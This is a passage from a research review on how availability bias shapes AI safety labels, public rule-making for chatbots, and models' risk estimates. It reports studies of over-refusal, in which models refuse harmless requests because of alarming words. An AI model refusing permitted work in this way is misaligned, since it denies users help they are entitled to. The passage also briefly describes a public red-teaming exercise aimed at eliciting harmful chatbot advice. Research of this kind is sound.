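Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied this kind of agreement, which they call endorsement. They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post once without special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a therapist. As a friend, the model agreed more with the user's interpretation of events and offered fewer alternatives, while as a therapist it did the reverse.

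To find out who notices endorsement, the researchers compared the judgements of two clinically trained raters, two language models and 94 American adults without such training. By majority vote, the lay raters detected 18 of the 30 instances (60%) that both experts had identified. When both experts found no endorsement, the lay raters agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters also found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4).

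The two language models agreed with the experts more closely than the lay raters did. On a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average rating, while the lay raters' average scored 0.41. But the two experts scored only 0.40 against each other, so "expert-confirmed" is a much less certain standard than a pharmacist's check of a dose.

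The study supports the idea that ordinary users overlook some undramatic problems, but it doesn't show that they do so *because* the problems are undramatic. Lay raters also missed a third of the cases in which the chatbot offered another way to see the situation, which is usually a good thing, so they may just find subtle features of a conversation hard to identify. Endorsement also isn't always harmful, since the sister may really be punishing her, and the researchers didn't measure what happened to anyone afterwards.

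The lay raters detected 60% of cases, as the annotators did for medicines in the invented example, but their false-alarm rate was 14% instead of 5%. If 10% of items contained endorsement, raters with these error rates would flag 18.6% of all items. A group can therefore miss many cases of an undramatic harm and still overstate how common it is.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Someone who asks a chatbot "How to kill a python process" wants to stop a computer program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses this question to explain over-refusal, in which a model rejects harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more often can make over-refusal worse.

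The best current evidence on how individual words affect refusals comes from Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They tested eight fairly small models that anyone can download. They took harmless requests that each model tended to refuse and replaced one word that seemed to trigger the refusal with a less alarming synonym. This reduced refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that didn't seem to matter changed them by at most 2 points.

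The researchers also ranked more than 71,000 words by how strongly each one pushed a model towards refusing. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest, above "bomb", "gun" and "hack", which also ranked high. When they added one of the ten highest-ranked words to the end of harmless requests that the model almost never refused, refusals rose by 37 points more than when they added a neutral word. But in nearly all these refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request, so it may have been refusing what now looked like a request for something sexual or violent.

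We would expect this behaviour if annotators had flagged too many harmless items with alarming words in them, but Zhang and colleagues didn't examine the models' training labels. It could also arise if every label were correct. If most harmful examples in the training data contain alarming words and most harmless ones don't, a model can use the words as a shortcut. Training sets may well have this flaw if their language is as openly alarming as that of some popular test sets. Models that judge safety use a similar shortcut. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) found that most of them preferred an answer with an apology to the same answer without one.

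Developers can counteract over-refusal by rewarding a model for answering harmless requests, as *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes. This could reduce needless refusals of questions about fireworks, but it wouldn't help the model detect a wrong dose.

### Order, recency and exposure to news

No published study seems to have tested whether annotators label a harm more strictly after reading news about it. Some research examines the order of questions and items, though most of it concerns hate speech or other subjective judgements.

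*Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes work by Beck and colleagues in which the order of two questions affected how annotators labelled tweets. The annotators judged whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of the tweets as hate speech when that question came first, and 39.3% when it came second. Perhaps some annotators who had already called a tweet offensive felt less need to call it hateful as well.

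The items an annotator has just seen may also affect their labels. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator tended to score texts as less subjective after scoring several highly subjective ones in a row. If safety labels work the same way, a wrong dose would look milder after ten gruesome images. Availability might have the opposite effect for similar items, because someone who has just read about several bombs would have more examples in mind when judging a question about fireworks. Both effects could occur, and one annotator's impression can't show which is stronger.

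Researchers often leave such effects out of their analyses. *Who and What?* (2026) examines how annotators' characteristics and the language of a text affect labels, but acknowledges that it doesn't account for the order of items. Annotators also contradict themselves for no obvious reason. According to *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, people who labelled hate speech twice agreed with their own earlier labels less than is usually assumed. Without a comparison group, a change in labels after a news story would therefore be weak evidence that the story caused it.

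*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) comes closest to testing availability directly. In its experiment, 104 people labelled ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Before labelling, 60 of them read about a related dispute and discussed it with a chatbot, which asked about their own experiences. This led to a short first-person account that they could reread as they worked. The other 44 went straight to labelling. Those who had recalled their experiences called 17.3% of the posts "clearly harmful", compared with 9.5% in the other group.

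This is roughly what availability would predict, but the participants knew the study was about lived experience and may have guessed that they were supposed to find harm. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but their main evidence against it is that participants who had recalled their experiences agreed with each other *less*, whereas a shared hint should have made them agree more. That is a reasonable argument, though the hint may have influenced some participants more than others.

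The higher ratings weren't necessarily mistakes, either. The posts contained no slurs or threats, and the researchers had written them so that people with relevant experience might see a harm that others would miss. Recalling an experience may have helped annotators notice an undramatic harm they would otherwise have overlooked.

Researchers could test the effect of news exposure with a fairly simple experiment. They could randomly assign annotators to read an article about either a bombing planned with a chatbot or gardening, then have everyone label the same answers about explosives and medicines, which experts had already checked. If those who read about the bombing flagged more harmless answers about explosives but no more harmful ones, the news would have made their labels worse. If they flagged more of both, it would have made them more cautious, and the team would have to decide whether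 the extra false alarms were acceptable.

### Differences in experience, culture and values

Annotators also disagree for reasons that have little to do with which examples come to mind. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) found that novice annotators gave more hate-speech labels to posts about social groups they thought of as highly competent. That bias could persist without recent exposure to news.

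Group differences can be harder to explain. In the study by Wang and colleagues, women saw a smaller gap than men did between how harmful an image was to them and how harmful it would be to others. This difference barely changed when the researchers removed 350 images with sexual or gender-related content, which suggests that it wasn't mainly a reaction to images of women. All the Black annotators rated one image involving a racial slur as safe, while all the others rated it as unsafe. The others may have reacted to an alarming word, or they may have followed a social rule about who can decide that such a word is harmless.

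One way to separate these explanations is to see whether a person's labels change when different examples come to mind, because labelling differences that come from culture or values should mostly persist. Munir and colleagues recruited some people with direct experience of the subject, such as migrants for the posts about immigration. These people didn't rate the posts as more harmful than other annotators did, but recalling experiences was associated with higher ratings. This suggests that what an annotator has in mind can matter more than her background, although the study's criteria for relevant experience were rather crude.

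Even so, the conversation may have reminded people of their values as well as of particular events. A better experiment would have some annotators describe an incident and others explain a principle before labelling. If only those who described an incident became stricter, that would suggest that availability was the cause.

The distinction affects what a developer should do when annotators disagree. If they disagree about a dose, a pharmacist can say who is right, and the developer can correct the label. No expert can settle the disagreement about the slur in the same way, and a majority vote would only hide it.

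## Does recent news shape what the public asks for in AI behaviour rules?

Recent news probably affects which dangers people mention when they propose rules from scratch, but the best-known public exercises gave them little chance to do that. Participants mostly voted on statements or ranked answers that other people had written, so the material organisers showed them probably mattered more than that week's headlines. To measure the effect of news directly, organisers would have to run the same exercise before and after a big AI story, and none of the organisers described here did.

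The evidence is all recent and comes from two exercises run by AI companies, a large experiment with news headlines, and a survey comparing experts with the public. The experiment is much better controlled than the rest, but it measured what people worry about rather than which rules they want.

### Proposing rules and voting on them

Suppose the chatbot team invites 1,000 members of the public to help write its rules. If asked to suggest a rule in his own words, a man who read about a chatbot and explosives that morning may write that the chatbot should never help anyone build a bomb. He is unlikely to write that it should ask a patient's age before suggesting a dose. But if the dosing rule is already on a list, he will probably vote for it, since agreeing is easy. His vote shows that he approves of the rule, but it doesn't show that he would have thought of it or that he cares about it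 much.

News can therefore affect which rules people propose by affecting what they remember. When people vote on a list of rules instead, the result depends heavily on who wrote the list, because a rule that isn't listed gets no votes, and the fault-tree experiments suggest that voters will hardly notice it is missing.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a written list of principles. During training, a model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle. As of 2023, the company's employees had written the whole list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into AI, asked 1,002 Americans to produce a different list.

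The sample resembled the adult population in age, gender, income and geography, but the organisers admitted only people who said they had read news about generative AI in the past four months and discussed it with friends or family in the past month. In a pilot without this filter, participants had submitted a lot of nonsense. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample much because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, but that is a much looser test than having both read and talked about generative AI. The exercise left out people whom AI news hadn't reached, who would have made a useful comparison.

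Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They normally had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement, so they had just read roughly 30 other people's rules when they proposed their own. Their proposals were therefore far from unprompted, and could have drawn on those rules rather than on anything participants remembered from the news.

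Participants submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that training couldn't achieve. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no means of doing so. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's own account, mentions another removed statement, which would have kept AI away from people with criminal records. Moderators could easily have removed a proposal inspired by a crime story.

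The researchers then sorted participants into two groups according to how they had voted, and gave each remaining statement a score:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

Multiplying the two groups' shares of support stops a large group from outvoting a small one. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's list would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. A statement with 85% support in both groups would just have missed it. After merging similar statements, they had 75 principles.

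The resulting principles don't look much like a list of headlines. More than half encourage good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The researchers merged overlapping statements, and the merged groups give a rough idea of the main themes. Thirteen statements were about accuracy and honesty, ten about objectivity, nine about keeping humans in charge of AI, and six about avoiding harm. Accuracy is an undramatic subject, but it would protect a patient from a wrong dose. A few principles concern vivid dangers, such as torture or a threat to humanity, but none mentions weapons.

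This seems to conflict with the prediction that people will name dramatic harms first, but the exercise tested it poorly. The organisers asked for rules for a chatbot, not for a list of dangers, and the high cut-off favoured statements that hardly anyone could object to. The moderators also removed duplicates, so a rule about bombs would have appeared once even if 200 people had proposed it. This removed the most useful evidence, because the number of people who independently write the same thing is a good measure of what comes to mind. The researchers published the data from before and after this processing, so somebody could still count the original proposals by topic.

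### The organisers' seed statements

The organisers started the list with 21 seed statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. In pilots without seeds, participants were often confused and proposed rules outside the scope of the exercise. The seeds therefore affected what people submitted, although neither account includes figures.

Huang and colleagues thought the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference to the final list, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear almost word for word among the 75 principles, which is about the same pass rate as for the other statements. The median score was 0.70, just under the cut-off, so slightly less than half of all statements passed. This comparison doesn't show how many participants wrote something because a seed had suggested it. To measure that, the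 organisers would have needed to give different seeds to different groups.

One unsuccessful seed statement was that the AI should not act as if it were giving official professional advice, such as medical or legal advice. Anthropic's own constitution has separate principles on medical, legal and financial advice, but the public constitution has none. The availability heuristic is a poor explanation for this, because participants didn't have to think of the rule themselves. They may have wanted medical advice from a chatbot. They also gave little support to a statement that AI should not give advice at all. An organiser can make sure that people consider an undramatic harm by listing it, but people may still reject a rule against it.

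### What the public's rules changed

Anthropic trained two small research models that differed only in their constitutions. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and the two were about equally good at language and mathematics. Some individual principles seem to have had large effects. One constitution included a principle to choose the "least scary" response, and when the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on that constitution refused while the other told one. The researchers wrote such prompts to bring out differences, so these examples don't show how often the models would disagree in ordinary use.

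The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller. For its Claude 3 models, the company added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights. It has since replaced the list with a longer constitution, which Fortune (2026) reported on in January. Anthropic treats this document as the final authority on how Claude should behave, and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback. Unlike a recruited sample, the people who comment select themselves, and someone alarmed by a recent story is probably more likely to write in.

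### OpenAI's ranking exercise

OpenAI sets out the rules for its models in a document called the Model Spec. By February 2025, it was running pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

Participants never read OpenAI's Model Spec. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that the company had selected, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model turned these disagreements into proposed changes.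 After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

This exercise did lead to changes in a company's actual rules, but it gave participants even less chance to bring up dangers they remembered than Anthropic's did. Participants could explain their rankings and write their own criteria for judging answers, but only about situations that OpenAI had chosen. The company wanted prompts where the ideal answer was a matter of opinion, so a factual question, such as one about a child's dose, would have been an odd choice. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, so the clustering of disagreements around politics and sex is weak evidence that the public cares most about those subjects.

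The reviewers also considered dangers that participants had little reason to think about. Someone who ranks four answers to a political question is judging one conversation, while OpenAI has to consider whether a permissive rule would let somebody manipulate millions of people. That risk may be a good reason to reject a popular proposal, but it also means that the staff's sense of danger affects the final rules.

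Organisers can also set the list of harms when they recruit the public as testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a red-teaming exercise in autumn 2024 that was open to any adult living in the United States. Its 457 participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film guide reveal spoilers. These harms are undramatic, but the organisers chose them, so they don't show which harms the participants would have chosen.

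### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics worry that stories about AI wiping out humanity make people care less about the harm AI does now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. If the critics are right, a public process for setting AI behaviour rules would neglect present harms if it were held after a burst of such stories.

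Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Each participant saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, about catastrophic risks, present harms such as bias, or AI's benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups.

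Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the catastrophic headlines changed these ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests the researchers ran. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
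| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harms | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
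| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, and they generally did not reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they also made people think AI was more capable of causing present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, argues that concerns about different AI harms usually go together.

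The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall, so the fall may well have been due to chance. But the procedure also changed, from each person rating one harm of each type in the second experiment to rating all of them in the third. Seeing the full list may have reminded people of harms that the headlines had led them to overlook.

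Participants also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had seen. This doesn't show that news coverage had no effect on their ratings, because the present harms were ones the news covers heavily, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The experiments did not compare a heavily reported present harm with one that people rarely hear about, such as wrong doses.

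### Rankings and fixed budgets

The critics could accept these results and still be right about priorities, because a harm can lose money from a fixed budget even when nobody cares about it any less. Suppose a woman rates her concern about extinction at 3 out of 10 and her concern about biased hiring software at 7. After reading the headlines, she raises extinction to 4 and leaves bias at 7, so the headlines haven't distracted her from bias. But if she divides 100 points between the two in proportion to her ratings, bias falls from 70 points to about 64.

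Participants in these experiments could rate everything highly, whereas the chatbot team can pay for only one set of tests. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank outcomes, but their published conclusions rest on the separate ratings. *AI X-risk in the news* describes a survey that asked people to rank AI among possible causes of human extinction before and after they saw a media item. AI could rise in that ranking only if another cause fell. But the other options were all causes of extinction too, so the survey couldn't test whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about ordinary harms.

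Reading five headlines in one sitting is also a weak imitation of a month of news, and the experiments studied individuals. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they leave open whether talk of existential risk affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), however, concludes that claims of distraction are largely unsupported and that attention to some immediate concerns has grown alongside discussion of existential ones. Such growth is to be expected while attention to AI as a whole is increasing, but it is less reassuring about a committee that must divide two hours among the items on a fixed agenda. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks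 More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks doesn't *automatically* make people less alert to present ones.

### Public and expert ratings

If news coverage distorts the public's priorities, people who know more about AI might rank its dangers differently. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, ranging from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated a random 15 scenarios on how likely, risky, beneficial and desirable they were.

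The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky and more beneficial. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario overall. The two groups mostly agreed about AI's use by criminals and about AI making medical diagnoses, but disagreed more about AI deciding legal cases or making political decisions.

The gap between the public and the experts on criminal use was not large, as it probably would have been if crime stories had badly distorted only the public's judgement. But the experts read the news too, so both groups could share the same error, as the students and League members in Eugene did. Most of the scenarios have no base rates, so it is impossible to say which group was closer to the truth. Experts who build AI may also underrate its risks because they benefit from it. Only about 25 experts rated each scenario, so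 the figures for single scenarios are less certain than those for the whole set.

Participants in this study also judged a prepared list of scenarios. The researchers drew these from expert workshops and earlier studies, and made sure they covered six areas of society, including law, religion and education. The comparison shows how people rate harms once somebody has mentioned them. A survey that first asked both groups to name the dangers themselves would give much better evidence about memory.

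### Timing and briefing materials

A small change in opinion could alter a set of rules if many statements are close to the cut-off. In Anthropic's exercise, a statement with 84% support in both groups would score 0.706 and fail, while one with 86% would score 0.740 and pass. A widely reported scandal might easily move support by two points. The median statement was so close to the cut-off that quite a few results could have depended on which week people voted.

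This is only a calculation, because the organisers ran the full exercise just once. The three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi took place in different months, but they also used different questions and samples, so comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of timing. They do show that reading material can change people's ratings within minutes. After reading a few headlines, people rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. A briefing pack that opened with an extinction scenario could presumably do the same.

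Briefing materials can raise concern without mentioning a catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern about AI. Most of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they have an interest in what persuades people. If they are right, extinction may be a less vivid danger than it sounds, since most people find it easier to picture losing their job.

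### Public concern as the thing to measure

Defenders of public input could reply that the influence of recent news is not a fault. In their view, the process is meant to find out what people want from a technology that affects them, and people who are worried because of something they read yesterday are still worried. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) argues that the public needs a say in how models behave because AI will shape how people work and communicate. Huang and colleagues borrow a related idea from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to discover the true moral theory. An organiser who discounted every concern that came from the news would be replacing the public's judgement with her own.

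This is a good reply for concerns that express a value, such as wanting the chatbot to be impartial, but a weaker one for concerns that rest on a mistake about how common a harm is. The two kinds of concern can be hard to tell apart. The reply also doesn't help a patient who never discovers that her dose was wrong.

The existing exercises also do not record concern very well. Anthropic's measured how widely people agreed with a rule, not how much they cared about it. Huang and colleagues accepted that some principles probably mattered more to people than others, but gave them all equal weight, so "Choose the response that is most friendly" counted as much as the principle against threatening humanity. Recording public concern would require asking people how strongly they felt about each rule, and asking again some months later to see whether they still felt that way.

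## Do language models repeat the distortions of their sources?

Language models can copy the proportions of the text they learn from, but they don't consistently exaggerate danger. In different studies, they have rated climate impacts higher than experts did and cybersecurity risks lower. This matters because developers now use models for some of the work this report has so far assigned to people. The chatbot team, for example, could ask a model to list the harms worth testing for, and that model learned from text by people who had read frightening headlines.

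The evidence is recent, and much of it concerns models that have since been replaced. One careful study traces a skew from training text to model output, but it is about countries rather than dangers. Most of the other studies compare models' answers with people's, often on dangers that have no base rate.

### Learning how often people mention things

In 2013, Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme described reporting bias as a problem for computers that learn about the world from text. People blink thousands of times a day but rarely write about it, while a single murder can lead to hundreds of articles. A program that estimated how often each happens by counting sentences about it could easily rank murder as more common than blinking.

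A language model does much more than count sentences, but the first stage of its training pushes it in the same direction. Developers show the model a piece of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the word that really comes next. For a phrase that appears many times, the best probabilities are simply the proportions in the text:

P(word | phrase) ≈ times the word follows the phrase / times the phrase appears

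This formula does not include how often events happen. A model trained only on the Eugene newspaper's reports of deaths would learn to complete "The cause of death was" with homicide nearly ten times as often as with suicide, even though more people died by suicide.

Language models also learn from medical textbooks and official statistics, and later stages of training change how they answer questions. So although reporting bias is a good reason to expect skewed output, researchers still have to measure the skew.

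### Country mentions as a test case

In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) gave ten language models phrases such as "I live in" and recorded the probability each model assigned to each of 127 countries as the next words. They compared these probabilities with each country's share of the world's English speakers, because the models had learned mainly from English text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers.

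The researchers counted a country as erased if its true share was more than three times the share the model predicted. To measure the total amount of erasure, they added up the following quantity for all the erased countries:

true share × log(true share / predicted share)

A country with 10% of the English speakers but only 2% of the predictions adds 0.10 × ln 5, or about 0.16, to the total. The total would be zero if every country's share of the predictions matched its share of English speakers. All ten models erased five countries (Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda), and larger models did about as badly as smaller ones.

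For one family of models, the researchers could also count how often each country appeared in the training text, so they could compare the world, the text and the model's output. The table shows the results for GPT-NeoX, the largest model in the family.

| Comparison | Erasure |
| --- | --- |
| Model's predictions compared with English speakers | 0.46 |
| Training text compared with English speakers | 0.46 |
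| Model's predictions compared with training text | 0.08 |

The model was close to its training text, and both were equally far from the real population. This is what we would expect if the model had learned how often people mention each country. Schwöbel and colleagues call this only a correlation, since they did not train a second model on text with different proportions. Part of the erasure could also come from how models split words, because a name split into several pieces tends to get a lower probability.

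A little extra training towards the population figures corrected a small version of GPT-2 and made it only about 5% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. But the correction required the right proportions, which developers rarely know for AI harms.

Completing a sentence is also different from answering a question. A model that rarely continues "I live in" with "Pakistan" may still give Pakistan's population correctly when asked.

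### What CogBias tests

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists "availability and salience" as one of eleven categories of bias, but it does not test models for the availability heuristic. It uses one dataset for each broad family of biases, and the dataset for this family tests whether the order of answers affects a model's choice. The model compares two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order, and counts as biased if it picks whichever answer comes first both times. GPT-4o-mini did this in 30% of cases, Llama-3.3-70B in 56% and Qwen2.5-72B in 66%.

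That is a serious problem for anyone who uses a model to judge answers, but it is unrelated to how often harms occur. The paper states in its limitations section that the benchmark doesn't cover the availability heuristic.

Availability does appear in another part of the study. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen two versions of an instruction about vivid and recent events, then trained a simple program to use a model's internal activity to identify which version it had received. The program was right about 98% of the time. Both versions were warnings, one that memorable events often feel more frequent than they are and the other that ease of recall is an unreliable guide to frequency. Telling these similar warnings apart doesn't show that either model overrates memorable dangers.

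Huang and colleagues also altered the models' internal activity to reduce bias. For this family, bias fell by about 28%, but they again measured it by whether the order of the answers mattered. Altering the activity in random directions reduced bias almost as much.

One item from another part of the benchmark could be adapted into a better test. The model estimates how likely a new line of cleaning products is to succeed, with or without being told that a rival's similar line has just done well. Researchers could replace this with a question about chatbots and explosives, and add a news story in half the trials. They would have to choose the story carefully. In the original item, the rival's success is real evidence about the market, so a model might be right to raise its estimate slightly.

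### Asking 241 models about extinction

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) is the largest survey of models' risk estimates. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. He took the wording from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which let him compare the models' answers directly with the researchers'.

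| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The answers from the 241 models varied far less than the researchers' did, but this doesn't make 10% a well-supported estimate, because the models learned from much the same text. Kauk warns that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may repeat published polls. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

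It isn't clear which figure the models would be repeating, since the researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16%. The models may be blending many published estimates, or later training may have made them less likely to give extreme answers.

Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did, but they didn't give higher estimates. More expensive models did, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk considers whether more capable models might base their answers partly on some knowledge of their own abilities. He accepts that his data don't show this, and that newer models may agree more closely because they share more training text.

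He also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four options. The models chose loss of control over AI 88% of the time and almost never chose malicious use. General news about AI covers malicious use heavily, so we would expect models that followed it to choose malicious use more often. But writing about human extinction is a small and unusual part of writing about AI, and it may concentrate on loss of control. The question also supplied the options, so the models didn't have to generate any dangers themselves.

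Because extinction has no base rate, the survey can't show whether 10% is too high or too low. Kauk suggests testing whether a model is repeating published estimates by withholding them from its training text. If the model still answered 10%, the figure would have to come from somewhere else.

### Summaries that keep the threats

A model can also distort the picture of a danger by keeping some details and dropping others. *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2023) tested this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The researchers asked it to shorten a text, then gave it each shortened version to shorten again, for three rounds in total.

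One text was a report on an invented brand of running shoe. It included threats (the strap could cause sprained ankles), other negative points (the fabric might smell) and neutral facts (the company analyses how a customer runs). ChatGPT mostly kept the threats and dropped the rest. It kept threats at a rate about 52 percentage points higher than other statements. It kept negative points that weren't threats at a rate only about 7 points higher than neutral ones.

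In another story, a man takes an old woman's bag and could be helping or robbing her. ChatGPT mostly interpreted ambiguous details like this negatively. People had shown the same tendencies in earlier experiments with the same materials.

Keeping the threats isn't necessarily a mistake. The report was supposed to help a friend decide whether to buy the shoes, and a friend would probably rather hear about sprained ankles than the fabric. A sprained ankle is also a fairly undramatic injury, so a model that favours threats might keep a warning about a wrong dose too. The experiment shows that the model favoured threats over harmless facts, but it didn't compare dramatic threats with undramatic ones.

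The effect on a reader could still be large. Suppose the chatbot team asks a model to summarise a month of feedback from 1,000 users, of whom 990 had no trouble and 10 reported something dangerous. A summary that describes all 10 problems and leaves out the other 990 users may help the team decide what to fix, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often the chatbot fails.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield thought later models would probably behave similarly, because they learn from similar text. But they tested only one model, which is now very old, and used only one wording of the request.

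### Models compared with experts

Some research suggests that models overstate dangers that people write about a lot. *Climate in the Machine*, a 2025 doctoral thesis at City University of Hong Kong, compared the answers of several GPT models with expert ratings from the 2023 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The models systematically rated the effects of climate change as worse than the experts did, especially when prompted to act as a climate scientist. Another model, used as a baseline, didn't exaggerate.

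Reporting bias alone cannot easily explain the effect of the role, since a model's training text is the same whichever role it plays. The instruction may lead the model to imitate how climate scientists speak in public, where they often have reason to stress the danger. If this also happens with other subjects, telling a model to label answers "as a safety expert" could make its labels stricter without making them more accurate.

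Other studies suggest the opposite. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) adapts the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's reasons and then revise their estimates. It replaces the experts with five copies of a model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer.

In one test, the language model panels estimated the chance that someone would successfully develop malware with the help of AI systems of varying ability. Two panels of human experts had answered the same questions, and differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. The GPT-5.1 panel was within 5.0 points of one human panel. The Claude Opus 4.1 panel differed from that same human panel by 12.8 points and gave higher estimates.

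In a study of ransomware, the models' estimates were close to the experts' for most probabilities but not for counts, such as how many attackers there are and how many attempts each one makes. A team needs these counts to work out how often a harm happens, so agreement on probabilities is only partly reassuring.

Estimates of how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea contrast most sharply with the thesis. For 2050, in a high-warming scenario, the human experts' median was 120 millimetres and both models' medians were about 65. These models were prompted to answer as ice specialists, so an expert role doesn't always make a model's estimates more alarming. The two studies used different models and questions, and Lorenz and Fritz also supplied a written briefing. The human experts had answered by 2019, and the models could have learned from later research. When Lorenz and Fritz added later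 observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by a further 11 to 28%.

Agreement within a model panel also calls for some caution, because five experts running on one model are closer to one opinion than to five. In the ransomware study, after the panellists had read the summary and revised their answers, those on the same model differed by only 0.5 points on average, while the same specialist on different models differed by 4.4.

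Models also gave consistently lower ratings than people in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (Pinto, Labaki and Miani, 2026). Fifty security professionals and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the risk in a set of cybersecurity scenarios from 0 to 10. The paper concludes that the models underestimated the risks, but it has no record of what happened to organisations in those situations. Someone who has cleaned up after a ransomware attack may remember it vividly and rate the next scenario too high. The professionals may also know about practical consequences that the models miss.

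If models simply repeated alarming coverage, we would expect them to rate cyberattacks at least as high as professionals do. The results suggest that ratings depend on the subject, the wording and the model, and that a developer can't correct a model's ratings by lowering them all by a fixed amount.

### Separating recall from judgement

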